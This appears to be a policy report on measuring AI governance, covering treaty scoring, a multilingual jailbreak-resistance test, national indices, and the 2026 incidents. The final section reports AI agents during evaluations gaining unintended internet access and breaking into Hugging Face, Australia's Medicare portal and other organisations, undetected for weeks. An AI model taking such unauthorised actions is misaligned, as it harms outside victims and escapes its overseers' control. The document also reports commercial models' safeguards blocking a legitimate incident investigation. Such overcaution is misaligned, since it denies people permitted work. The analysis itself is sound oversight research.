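This scheme describes an agreement's legal form, so it needs a practical question alongside it: has anyone used the mechanism?

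| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Low now, high once in force | Low | Low | No |
| International Network | Low | Moderate | Low | Yes |
| US-China incident channel | Low | Low | Low | No known use |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on research by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, explains that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member countries. Two years later, only the EU had ratified it. Until the convention takes effect, its signatories have little more than a general duty not to defeat its purpose.

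The convention's precision is low because each party can choose its own measures for carrying it out. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert who contributed to the drafting, said that negotiators had "watered down" the text into broad principles (Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*). Delegation will remain low even after the convention takes effect. A conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor progress, but it will not be a court and will have no power to punish anyone. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a binding treaty in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign it can take credit for supporting human rights without having to change much at home.

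The Network has no treaty, so its obligation score is low. Its precision is moderate because its guidance is fairly specific. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. It does not commit governments to test any model or act on a bad result.

Britain coordinates the Network but cannot give orders to its members, so delegation is low too. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". In September, Washington reportedly asked companies to keep new models from AISI, even though the United States and Britain are both members. But the members have run tests together, so the Network is the only one of the three with a record of use.

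The US-China channel resulted from a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the accompanying dialogue would meet by November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that the two governments were still creating the channel, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The channel will let each country quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. Bessent's description does not specify what counts as serious or how quickly a warning must come. By contrast, the convention on nuclear accidents that governments adopted after Chernobyl lists what a country must report, including the time, place and nature of the accident.

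The "used" column is harder to interpret for an emergency channel, because a year without calls may simply be a year without emergencies. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, and their leaders used it during the Six-Day War in 1967. In between, operators sent test messages every hour, so both sides knew that it worked. But even when a line works, one side may refuse a call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

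For the AI channel, the share of test messages answered and the time taken to answer them would be better indicators than the number of real warnings. Joint drills would also help. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviewed 24 countries and found a clear gap in cross-border exercises.

Adding the scores together would be a mistake. Once the convention takes effect, it could have the highest total of the three before it has changed anything, while the Network's total would reflect little of the work it has already done.

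### A joint test in ten languages

The Network ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the second, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with teams from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Of the Network's ten current members, only the US is missing from that list.

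The teams wanted to know whether a model's safeguards hold up in different languages. They chose two open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they did not have to negotiate access with a company. They prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The ten languages ranged from English, French and Mandarin, which have plenty of training data, to Kiswahili and Telugu, which have much less.

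The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). Human reviewers and another language model assessed the answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied with language and type of harm. The teams also compared the automated judge's verdicts with those of the human reviewers and found that its reliability varied. An evaluator that relied only on the automated judge could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a model's safety in some languages.

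The differences between languages are hard to interpret because they could come from the model, the translation or the reviewers. If Korean reviewers were stricter than Kenyan ones, for example, the same model would look less safe in Korean. The teams recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for reviewers and more thorough checks on the automated judge.

Future exercises could measure the reviewers' part in this by having two teams mark the same answers. The agreement rate would need to be corrected for chance, because two teams that each mark 90% of answers as safe at random will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 85% would then be barely better than guessing. One standard correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it gives (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82),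 or about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The Network drew on this exercise for its third, in which the same nine members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The teams focused on how to run such tests rather than on how the models scored. A year later the Network completed its guidance for evaluators.

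This work is slow but useful, because two countries that trust each other's methods don't both have to test every model for everything. But the exercise used models that were already public, so the teams never had to decide together whether a dangerous new model should be released, which would be a much harder test of coordination.

### Whether treaties change outcomes

None of the AI agreements has existed long enough to show an effect on harm, so the best evidence comes from other fields. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., PNAS, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

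Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Hoffman and colleagues compared the features negotiators can choose when designing a treaty, and only enforcement mechanisms showed the potential to make treaties in those other fields more effective.

On this evidence, AI agreements are unlikely to change much, since none of the three scored above has an enforcement mechanism. But the review also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments saw as normal behaviour, rather than through slower legal processes. Non-binding declarations might do some of that too.

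The review warrants caution because governments choose which treaties to join. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply because a treaty requires little they wouldn't have done anyway. The same problem affects the finding on enforcement, because governments may accept penalties only where they already expect to comply. If so, part of the apparent benefit of enforcement would have occurred without it.

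A very successful treaty can be difficult to study. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so few non-members remain to compare with its members.

Poor records can also hide a treaty's success. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that human rights monitors have become stricter, so a country can improve and still receive the same score. Trade is much easier to record than torture, which may explain some of the gap between trade and human rights treaties. Counts of AI incidents would have the same problem, because a treaty that improved reporting would raise the number of known incidents.

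The scheme's three dimensions also don't capture the pressure a treaty can put on countries to join. Abbott and his colleagues classed the Montreal Protocol as low on delegation, yet it restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a strong reason to join. A table of AI agreements should therefore also record what a government loses by breaking the rules or refusing to join.

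Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Finnish and Norwegian call. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, and that the EU and the US could already enforce their existing laws against them. He is right that a treaty with real penalties would take a long time to negotiate, but most countries that signed the call have no frontier developers to regulate. Kenya and Moldova, for example, can hope for American and European enforcement but can't adopt it as their own policy.

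### Overlapping bodies

People tend to call a long list of international bodies fragmentation. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared one central organisation with many separate ones. A central body would be more efficient and have more political weight, and it could make it harder for governments to choose the forum with the weakest rules. But it could also be slow and brittle, and it might have to weaken its rules to attract members. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and that researchers should watch whether the separate bodies organise themselves or prove inadequate.

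Measuring coordination by the number of international bodies would count fragmentation as progress, despite the burdens it places on countries. Every new forum needs delegates, and a small country may have only two or three officials who know the subject. Kazakhstan has signed both the September call and the WAICO agreement, so it could end up with two sets of standards to follow.

The more hopeful reading is that overlap provides backups. If three ways to warn another country about an AI incident each failed 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would fail together only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the failures all had the same cause, such as a breakdown in relations between Washington and Beijing, three channels would be hardly any better than one.

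The September call, the Paris Call and the US-China agreement all include sharing information about incidents, but none had produced a finished channel by November. The first two are promises, and the US-China channel was still being built. A count of commitments would include all three and so overstate how many backups exist.

Many of the bodies do different work. The UN panel summarises research, the Network works on test methods, and WAICO says it will focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in poorer countries. This could become a sensible division of labour if they use each other's work. The signatories of the Paris Call have promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, "building on existing frameworks". Adopting the Network's guidance would save them time and make their results easier to compare, whereas writing new methods would add another international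 standard and leave an evaluator in Nairobi or Singapore to work out which one to follow.

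## National scores that combine many indicators

A composite index scores a whole country rather than a treaty, by weighting and combining dozens of indicators. Politicians notice the results. When Nigeria rose 42 places to 38th of 135 countries in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, its digital economy minister said this reflected "deliberate work", according to Premium Times' *Nigeria ranks first in Africa, 38th globally in responsible AI index*.

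A country's rank depends on choices that the ranking's makers could reasonably have made differently, and readers can't see those choices from the rank alone. A ranking is therefore a less direct answer to whether a country's institutions are keeping up than it seems.

### From indicators to a rank

To build an index, researchers first choose the indicators, then collect evidence for each country. The 2025 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, uses 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). If a figure is missing, researchers can leave the country out or impute the figure, which means estimating it, for example from similar countries.

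The next step is to put the indicators on one scale, because a number of laws can't be added to a percentage of trained officials. A common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1, and places the rest proportionally between them. If the leading country has 12 AI laws and the last has none, a country with three gets 0.25. If the leader passes another 12, a country that still has three drops to 0.125.

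Equal weights can still give indicators very different influence on a national score. According to *Data Critique*, a page on a UCLA website, Oxford Insights' 2024 edition weighted all its indicators, dimensions and pillars equally and took the plain average at each level. An indicator then counts for half of its dimension's score if the dimension has two indicators, but for a tenth if it has ten.

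The last step combines the weighted scores, and it can determine which country ranks first. For example, two hypothetical countries might each have scores for three parts of governance capacity.

| | Understanding AI | Setting rules | Getting rules followed | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Country B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

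The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three, which puts A ahead. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root (for A, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, whose cube root is 0.43), which puts B well ahead. Changing the weights can also reverse the order. If getting rules followed counts for half of the total, A's arithmetic mean falls to 0.50.

The geometric mean suits AI governance better than the arithmetic mean, because one missing part can make the others ineffective. Country A understands AI and has good rules, but companies mostly ignore the rules. An arithmetic mean lets the country's understanding and good rules make up for poor compliance. The United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010, partly for this reason.

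A single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Iida and colleagues give Bolivia 0 for policy capacity and 45 for public sector adoption, so a geometric mean would rank it level with a country that scored zero on everything. Index makers can avoid this by setting a minimum score above zero, but then they have to choose the minimum.

These choices affect real rankings too. Iida and colleagues rank Denmark 11th and China eighth, but a plain average of the six pillar scores they published would put Denmark fifth and China 12th. Their ranking must therefore weight or combine the pillars in some other way.

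### The World Internet Conference assessment

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh avoided the problem of combining scores in their review of 24 countries by not calculating a total for any country. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing, published the review in November 2026. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using laws, official announcements and other public evidence up to 31 August 2026. The answers determined the country's tier, from S (the highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators, which are grouped into six dimensions.

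Each tier has required conditions, so a strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. The incident reporting indicator is an example.

| Tier | What a country needs for incident reporting |
|---|---|
| S | An official channel for reports, a legal duty to report, arrangements for sharing information and a record of handling a specific incident, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database |
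| A | An official channel, a legal duty and a record of handling a specific incident |
| B | A channel, a duty or a sharing arrangement; or both a record of handling an incident and a response to a listed one |
| C | A record of handling an incident, or a response to a listed one |
| D | None of these |

A country can't reach Tier A until its officials have dealt with an actual AI incident, so a country that has had no incidents can't rise above Tier B, however good its preparations. The rules are more lenient for Tier B, which a government gets for opening a reporting page even if nobody ever uses it.

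Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat Tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the share of assessments that reached those tiers, along with the weakest indicator in each dimension.

| Dimension | Share in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator (countries out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and implementation (7) |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
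| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Standard-setting had some of the strongest results, with 16 of the 24 countries in the top two tiers, compared with six for incident reporting. The tier rules account for some of this gap, though governments may also find it much easier to write standards than to learn from accidents. To reach Tier A for standard-setting, a country needs published national standards, which may be exact copies of international ones, a seat on the ISO/IEC committee for AI, and one supporting arrangement, such as a public work plan. A government can do all of that without any contact with an AI company.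 The difference between 51% and 36% likewise reflects both how ready countries are and how hard it is to qualify.

The choice of countries affects the percentages as well. Thirteen of the 24 countries have high incomes, and the poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India. EU laws count separately for France, Germany and Italy, so the AI Act can add three countries to a total.

Zeng Yi works at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which build or sell AI, and groups such as SaferAI. A ranking of China against its rivals by such a group would invite suspicion. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say that nobody should read the assessment as "a judgment or ranking", and they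 list countries alphabetically within income groups. Readers could still combine the tiers into a total score, but they would have to choose the weights themselves.

### What the better-known measures count

The table compares five other measures. Three are composite indices of AI. The remaining two are the Stanford AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics that includes counts of laws, and the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover government in general.

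| Measure and latest edition | What it counts | Perceptions | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index, 2025 | 43 indicators of AI development and governance in 40 countries | Some, from surveys of public attitudes | Recorded AI incidents, as a sign of exposure to risk |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | 69 indicators of policy, infrastructure and use of AI in 195 countries | Some in earlier editions, through the World Bank's scores | Some benefits, such as online public services |
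| OECD.AI Index, 2026 | 28 indicators of how OECD members carry out the organisation's AI recommendation | Partly what governments report about themselves | Progress on policy, with no measure of harm prevented |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Laws that mention AI, among much else | None in the counts of laws | Recorded AI incidents, listed separately |
| Worldwide Governance Indicators, yearly | Six aspects of government, such as corruption and the rule of law | Almost entirely | Perceived ones, none specific to AI |

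The OECD (2026) built its index around five policy areas, which include research investment and workers' skills as well as rules. A high score could therefore reflect a strong AI industry more than strong regulators.

The World Bank's governance indicators combine surveys of households and firms with expert ratings. Unlike bare ranks, the scores come with margins of error. For most of the indicators' history, though, the World Bank set the world average to zero each year, so the scores could show one country overtaking another but not governments everywhere improving or falling behind, which is what the pacing problem is about.

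The Stanford counts are simpler. The latest edition came out in April 2026 (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game*, 2026). Its law counts rely on searches for laws that mention AI, so a clause about AI in a budget bill can count as much as a law that regulates every large developer.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues note in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) that American states passed one AI law in 2016 and 131 in 2024. They also cite a review in which reviewers of public records could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Some of the unverified requirements may have been implemented without a public record, but a count of laws would include them all whether or not they were implemented.

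A law can also take effect without giving the public rights they can enforce. Gaikwad and colleagues examined 49 governance documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but expressly creates no enforceable right, so someone who never gets a notice can't use the framework to demand one. In 2025 the federal government kept the duty on agencies to list their AI systems but dropped the duty to notify the people affected.

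The Global Index on Responsible AI measures implementation as well as policy. Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a release from the index's publisher, reports evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a framework was active (45% in the Global South). Counting strategies and laws alone would make them look nearly twice as effective. The index also lowers a country's final score for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks (*Global Index on Responsible AI*, 2026), which makes it one of the few composites in which bad conduct can offset the credit a country gets for its policies.

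Incident counts come closest to measuring an outcome, but they vary enormously with the method. AI News, citing the Stanford index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's automated monitor, which scans far more sources, averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026, a rate of about 3,900 a year and almost eleven times the database's 2025 count. A rise in either count could mean more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it.

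### Whether the indices agree

If several indices measured the same thing well, they would rank countries in roughly the same order. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared the scores from seven indices. The average correlation between pairs was 0.33, where 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Oxford Insights' index had a correlation of 0.93 with the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, but 0.50 with AGILE.

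Part of this difference comes from which countries each index covers. When indices include nearly every country, the gap between rich and poor countries dominates the scores, so the indices tend to agree. AGILE covers 40 countries, many of them wealthy, and differences among similar countries are harder to measure consistently. The 0.93 may therefore overstate how well the Oxford Insights and IMF indices agree, and the 0.50 may understate AGILE's agreement with other indices. Levy Yeyati proposes his own index, which gives him a reason to stress the others' faults, but he lists differences in coverage and timing among the possible causes.

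The indices agree more about the top-ranked countries than the averages suggest. Singapore, the UK and South Korea are among AGILE's best performers, according to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*. Oxford Insights ranks them seventh, third and fifth. The indices agree less about lower-ranked countries and when one of them concentrates on rights.

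| Country | Oxford Insights, 2025 (of 195) | Responsible AI, 2026 (of 135) |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 10th | 1st |
| Ireland | 17th | 3rd |
| Italy | 25th | 2nd |
| South Africa | 65th | 77th |
| Nigeria | 70th | 38th |

Ranks from lists of different lengths need to be converted to percentiles before they can be compared. Nigeria's ranks on the two lists are 32 places apart, but it is in the top 28% of one and the top 36% of the other, a much smaller difference. More surprisingly, Libya ranks third in Africa for responsible AI but 134th in the world on Oxford Insights' list. However, its responsible AI score is 29.24 out of 100, and the next two African countries are within about a point of it, so a few different answers could change its rank.

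The indices differ most noticeably in where they rank China. Oxford Insights placed it 23rd in 2024 and eighth in 2025. AGILE's first edition, in 2024, ranked it second of 14 countries, according to Zawya's *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*. In July 2026 it also came second in an index from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026)).

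Chinese institutions produced both of the indices that put China second. National bias is one possible explanation, but there are others. AGILE covers the development of AI as well as its governance, and China is strong in development. Iida and colleagues also concede that China's position in their index probably understates its capabilities, because outsiders can see little of what its government does.

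### Scoring what countries publish

Researchers who score public documents can give credit only for what they find, so countries that publish more tend to score higher. The World Economic Forum notes that countries with public data on AI governance score "markedly higher" in AGILE, and takes this as a sign that transparency drives progress. But the result would look the same if transparency only made a country easier to score.

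Under the World Internet Conference's rules, two countries with identical systems for handling AI incidents could get different grades. A country that posts its case records online could reach Tier A, while one that sends them only to ministries and banks would get a B. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that a "No" means only that their researchers found no evidence in the sources they used.

Publication does have some value of its own, because a hospital abroad can learn from an incident only if it is published. The extra tier is therefore partly deserved.

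Scores can also be too high, which is a more serious error, when a country has good documents but has done little to put them into practice. Oxford Insights gives France 97 out of 100 for public sector adoption of AI, the third-highest score in the world. But France came last of ten countries in a 2026 survey of public servants, and nearly 45% of the French respondents said they never used AI at work (The News International's *Which countries are worst and best in public sector AI race?*).

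The survey has limits too. It covered 3,335 people across the ten countries, and Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* discloses that Google, which sells AI tools, sponsored the survey. A government can also run excellent online services while few of its staff use a chatbot. Even so, taking the 97 to mean that French officials routinely work with AI would be a serious mistake.

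Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) make a similar comparison for cybersecurity in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*. They examine the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which its developers and partners have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, then place the country at one of five stages, from "start-up" to "dynamic". Donors use the results to decide where to send money.

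Albayaydh and Flechais compare these assessments with conditions in homes, drawing mainly on earlier fieldwork in Jordan. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. But a domestic worker in Amman may not know that the living room camera sends video to her employer's phone, or whom to complain to if she objects. A country can score well on public awareness for running a campaign, even if the campaign never reached her in a language she reads.

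They call this the "last-mile governance gap" and trace it to four causes: people don't understand the rules, whoever controls the device has power over others in the home, people can't access complaints procedures, and some households lack the money or connections to use the available protections. Studies from Kenya and China describe similar problems.

Albayaydh and Flechais combine existing studies and don't estimate how many households the gap affects. They also accept that the model's focus on institutions limits its scope but isn't a defect. Their criticism applies most strongly to scores that people read as measures of how well the public is protected. It applies less to frontier AI models, because a safeguard inside such a model can protect people who have never heard of the regulator that asked for it.

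### Comparing a country with itself

Defenders of indices can accept most of these criticisms and still find indices useful. The World Economic Forum says an index is valuable for revealing gaps rather than for ranking countries. A minister who learns that her country has no law requiring AI incidents to be reported knows what to fix, whatever the country's rank. If the researchers overlooked such a law, she can easily correct the finding by sending them the text.

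The other defence is that an index lets people compare a country with its own past. If a country publishes about as much each year, its publishing habits affect each year's score equally and have little effect on the difference between them.

Comparing scores across years works only if the method stays the same, and it often doesn't. Between 2024 and 2025, Oxford Insights went from 40 indicators to 69 and changed its central question from how ready governments were to use AI in public services to how far they could harness it for the public. China rose 15 places between those editions, so its ranks don't show how much the country itself changed. Oxford Insights also replaced the 2025 scores a month after publishing them because the first set contained errors. AGILE grew from 14 countries to 40 between its first two editions. Publishers could solve much of this problem by recalculating the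 previous year's scores with the new method and printing both.

The World Internet Conference assessment is the first in a planned annual series. If the next report keeps the same countries and tier rules, it will show whether more than six of them have working arrangements for incident reporting. That will be a fair test of progress, but it can't measure improvement beyond Tier S, the highest tier. A country could stay in that tier for years with the same arrangements while AI systems become far more capable.

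Of the indices compared here, AGILE comes closest to dealing with that problem. It is based on the principle that the level of governance should match the level of development. But AI development is also one of the index's four pillars, so a country can raise its score by building more AI without governing it any better. Plotting the governance pillars against the development pillar would follow the principle more closely, because it would show where a country's AI industry had outgrown its institutions instead of moving that country up the ranking.

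## How institutions performed in the incidents of 2026

In several incidents between April and July 2026, AI agents run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AISI took unauthorised actions against real organisations. Incidents like these show whether a country's preparations work. National scores describe only the preparations themselves, and no index measures how well anyone handled these cases.

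### Four intervals

The response to an incident can be divided into four intervals:

- **Detection time** runs from the event until somebody notices it.
- **Notification time** runs from detection until a public authority hears about it.
- **Response time** runs from that notice to an official action, such as opening an inquiry or ordering a company to withdraw a model.
- **Reform time** runs from the action to a lasting change in the rules.

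Together they make up the time from an event to a new rule. Regulatory lag, by contrast, starts when a capability appears, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Different groups control each interval. Detection depends mostly on companies and the victims, while notification depends on what the law requires and what companies volunteer. Public institutions fully control only response and reform, so a long total time doesn't necessarily mean that a government was slow.

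| Case (2026) | Event | Who found it, and when | Authorities told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face, week of 13 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | None mentioned in Anthropic's account | 30 July |
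| Google's tests | May | Irregular, a testing contractor, which told Google in late July | Yes, but Google gave no date | 18 September |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | AISI is itself a public body | Early August |

### Who noticed

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, found the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

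The detection time was therefore three to six days for the victim and ten for OpenAI, which made the connection on 20 July. The company's figure could arguably be 55 days, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates its agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May. One OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

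Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. It began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified break-ins at three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone undetected for between 85 and 114 days. Anthropic told the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims the company had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

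The Australian government hadn't noticed the Medicare breach either. A law that required only victims to report AI incidents would have been useless in these cases, because the victims didn't know anything had happened. The duty has to fall on developers as well, since they hold the records of what their agents did.

Of the five cases, AISI's was the best in how quickly staff acted once alerted. AISI's *Incident Report* says that they ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of an alert on 28 July, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly." But the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI conceded that its general security monitoring picked up the activity after the fact, because it had no live monitoring of the test. An evaluator's response would therefore look very different depending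 on whether it published the three days it took to notice the behaviour or the hour it took to stop it.

AISI found no resulting harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute. It promised live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. The Zero Energy tests it reported in December ran without internet access, so at least some of its practice had changed within about four months.

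Hugging Face's investigation also showed that responding to an incident can depend on having a suitable AI model ready, a capacity that nobody measures. Its staff needed AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the work because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A government investigator could run into the same obstacle. An index could easily include a yes-or-no indicator for whether a national cybersecurity agency has such a model ready.

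### Nine days in Canberra

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order.

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds aggregated figures rather than patients' histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. The company's security team had logged the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

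The Australian government was notified 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which makes the delay 84 days, but that is the American date, while the notification date of 10 September is Australian. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to notify the government.

What happened next depends on the government alone, and here too the measured interval depends on where it ends.

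| Step by the Australian government | Date | Days after OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September | 5 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 9 |
| Albanese announces the breach and a taskforce | 24 September | 14 |
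| The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review | 10 November | 61 |

OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, so nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has since said that AI has cut the time between finding a security weakness and exploiting it to about ten hours. By his figure, an attacker who found the same weakness that night could have exploited it long before anyone opened the email.

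Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes him as saying it took "way too long." His complaint was justified, because his deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, and the government still received no formal notice until then. But faster notice would not have fixed the failure of government systems to detect the breach. Albanese said the investigation would also examine the reasons for that failure, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

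Services Australia has been slow with its own notices too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the 165 data breaches that the agency reported to Australia's privacy regulator from 2018–19 to 2024–25. The agency took 50 days or more to report 117 of them (71%). OpenAI's 29 days look bad, but not unusual beside that record. The agency had a duty to report those breaches, which suggests that such a duty achieves little without a short deadline.

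The World Internet Conference assessment would credit a government for handling such an incident whether its staff read the warning after ten minutes or after a day and a half.

### Who could have acted

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent got the data without breaking any current Australian law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against unauthorised intrusion. Enforcement would be difficult because such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI said that its models took actions the company had not intended.

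The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not investigated the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. The prime minister had denounced the breach to the international press, but no agency had filed a report. A survey of legal powers would miss this kind of failure.

Australia has ambitious plans for reform. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties." According to HeadTopics, the regulator would also evaluate models, and companies would have to report breaches within a fixed time, with some protection from penalties if they reported promptly. This protection is sensible, because a company that expects a fine for every breach it reports has a reason to search its records less carefully. The government is also considering a new offence of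 failing to prevent an AI model from doing serious harm. But the legislation is not due until 2027, so the reform time could not yet be measured in December 2026.

The European Commission could not yet fine companies that make general-purpose models when OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. It gained that power 12 days later. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained to Soares that Europe's response "has been silence."

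It remained unclear whether the AI Act covered the breach, so the Commission might have had no case even with its new powers. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model is released. The breach happened during an internal test, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that caused most of the damage. On a plain reading, the Act didn't apply. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, also took part, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind, but this test reached another company's servers, which makes it hard to describe as confined to a laboratory.

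This gap affects more than one case. In at least four of the five incidents, the models were running without some of their usual safeguards, as is common when evaluators want to know the most a model can do. The law is therefore weakest during testing, when models have the fewest safeguards.

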